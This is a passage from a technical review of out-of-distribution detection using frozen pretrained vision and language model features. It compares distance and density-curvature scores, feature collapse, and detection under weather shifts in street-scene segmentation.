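The largest such networks were trained on enormous image collections, and recent studies use their features without further training. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used features from DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, and scored each image by its distance from the nearest ImageNet training features. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, this method accepted an average of 29% of out-of-distribution images across four datasets of plants and animals, scenes and textures. With a network of similar size trained to match images with captions, it accepted 54%.

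On two sets that Zhao and colleagues consider harder, the figures were 9% and 77%. DINOv2 oddly does better on the harder sets, though at least one of them, ImageNet-O, is hard mainly because its images fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training tasks. A caption describes the image as a whole, so a network trained on captions has no reason to keep fine detail, while a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image has one. But the networks also learned from different image collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

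Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compared two scores over 59 pairings of a frozen network with a detection task. One is the Mahalanobis distance with a single Gaussian for all the familiar data, so it needs no class labels. The other, ReSCOPED, looks at the shape of the density around each point. It trains a small diffusion model on the features to estimate s(z), the gradient of the log density, and computes

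T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves at z. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ = d, so T = ‖z‖²/d. Almost all samples have a squared length near d and so a T near 1. A vector twice as long has T = 4, and the zero vector has T = 0, although the density is highest there. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are rare among familiar inputs, whether they are too high or too low.

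Barkley and colleagues tested ReSCOPED on networks from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. With the largest one, it separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.943, close to the results of networks fine-tuned on labelled data. The two scores differed most on weaker networks. As the networks grew, both scores improved and the gap became negligible. Familiar features spread out more in the larger networks, but OOD features moved out even more, and a distance score depends on the ratio of the two.

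The pattern was the same for language. On BERT's frozen hidden states, ReSCOPED was better at spotting requests outside a chatbot's services, and the Mahalanobis distance was better at telling film reviews from other texts. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, both scores improved with size and converged. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds for the largest model, so it can check a request before the model starts to answer.

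Neither study directly measured whether these features still collapse. But if a share p of the OOD images collapses fully, the AUROC can be at most 1 − p/2, so an AUROC of 0.943 means that at most about 11% of the CIFAR-10 images fully collapsed. In that case, the features avoided large-scale total collapse without any explicit constraint on distances.

Further training can undo some of this. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four OOD sets. They attribute this to the complex boundaries between a thousand classes. Feature collapse could also explain it, which would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that pre-trained networks lost effective rank when trained further on a single domain. So current evidence for collapse comes mainly from networks trained or fine-tuned on a narrow task.

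The successful results with frozen features don't show where a pre-trained network would place an input unlike anything in its pre-training data. A network pre-trained on a vast collection has probably seen house numbers, animals and textures of many kinds, so these images aren't new to it, even though they are OOD with respect to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### New objects and changed conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because it shows a new kind of object or because it shows a known kind under new conditions, such as rain. Sensitive features change in both cases. A detector can even succeed by using differences that don't matter. Barkley and colleagues shrank all the images in their smaller datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again so that a detector couldn't recognise a dataset by its resolution.

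Franchi and colleagues tested both kinds of change together on MUAD, a set of simulated street scenes that leaves some objects, such as trains and animals, out of the training images. The networks had to label every pixel and flag those belonging to new objects. The second column gives LDU's segmentation quality, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The last column gives its false alarm rate, the share of familiar pixels it flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the new ones.

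| Test scenes with new objects | Segmentation quality, LDU | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ensemble | AUROC, LDU | False alarms, LDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather | 58% | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.882 | 35% |
| Mild bad weather | 36% | 0.635 | 0.654 | 0.778 | 54% |
| Severe bad weather | 21% | 0.602 | 0.610 | 0.711 | 64% |

Bad weather made new objects much harder to find with every method, because familiar roads and cars also looked unusual. LDU performed best throughout, although Monte Carlo dropout's AUROC fell slightly less, from 0.844 to 0.686. Adding spectral normalisation to the softmax network to preserve pixel distances lowered its AUROC in all three conditions. It also cut segmentation quality from 69% to 54% in ordinary scenes without new objects.

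An alarm about a rain-soaked car is false if its purpose is to report new kinds of objects, but often correct if its purpose is to warn of likely mistakes, because segmentation quality fell by almost two thirds in severe weather. Postels and colleagues argued in 2020 that epistemic uncertainty should serve the second purpose and rise only for those OOD inputs on which the model does worse. Detecting OOD inputs, by contrast, doesn't depend on how well the model performs on them.

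Their reconstruction experiments show that the two aims can diverge. They rotated digits and added noise to house numbers in small steps. Networks trained with a stronger reconstruction term flagged more of the altered images but classified them just as accurately as networks trained without the term. The extra flags reflected greater sensitivity to the input, not additional mistakes. This also makes λ hard to choose, because accuracy doesn't show how many images should be flagged.

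In 2022 Postels and colleagues similarly argued that DDU ranks mistakes poorly because features also contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. SNGP, which did better, takes its uncertainty from the prediction itself.

Changing the threshold can't resolve the conflict. Suppose familiar objects score up to 2 in sunshine and up to 4 in rain, while a new object scores 3. A threshold of 2.5 flags the new object but also many familiar objects in rain, and a threshold of 4.5 flags neither. Adding rainy scenes to the training data can lower the scores of familiar objects in rain, but this approach only works for weather that someone thought to include.
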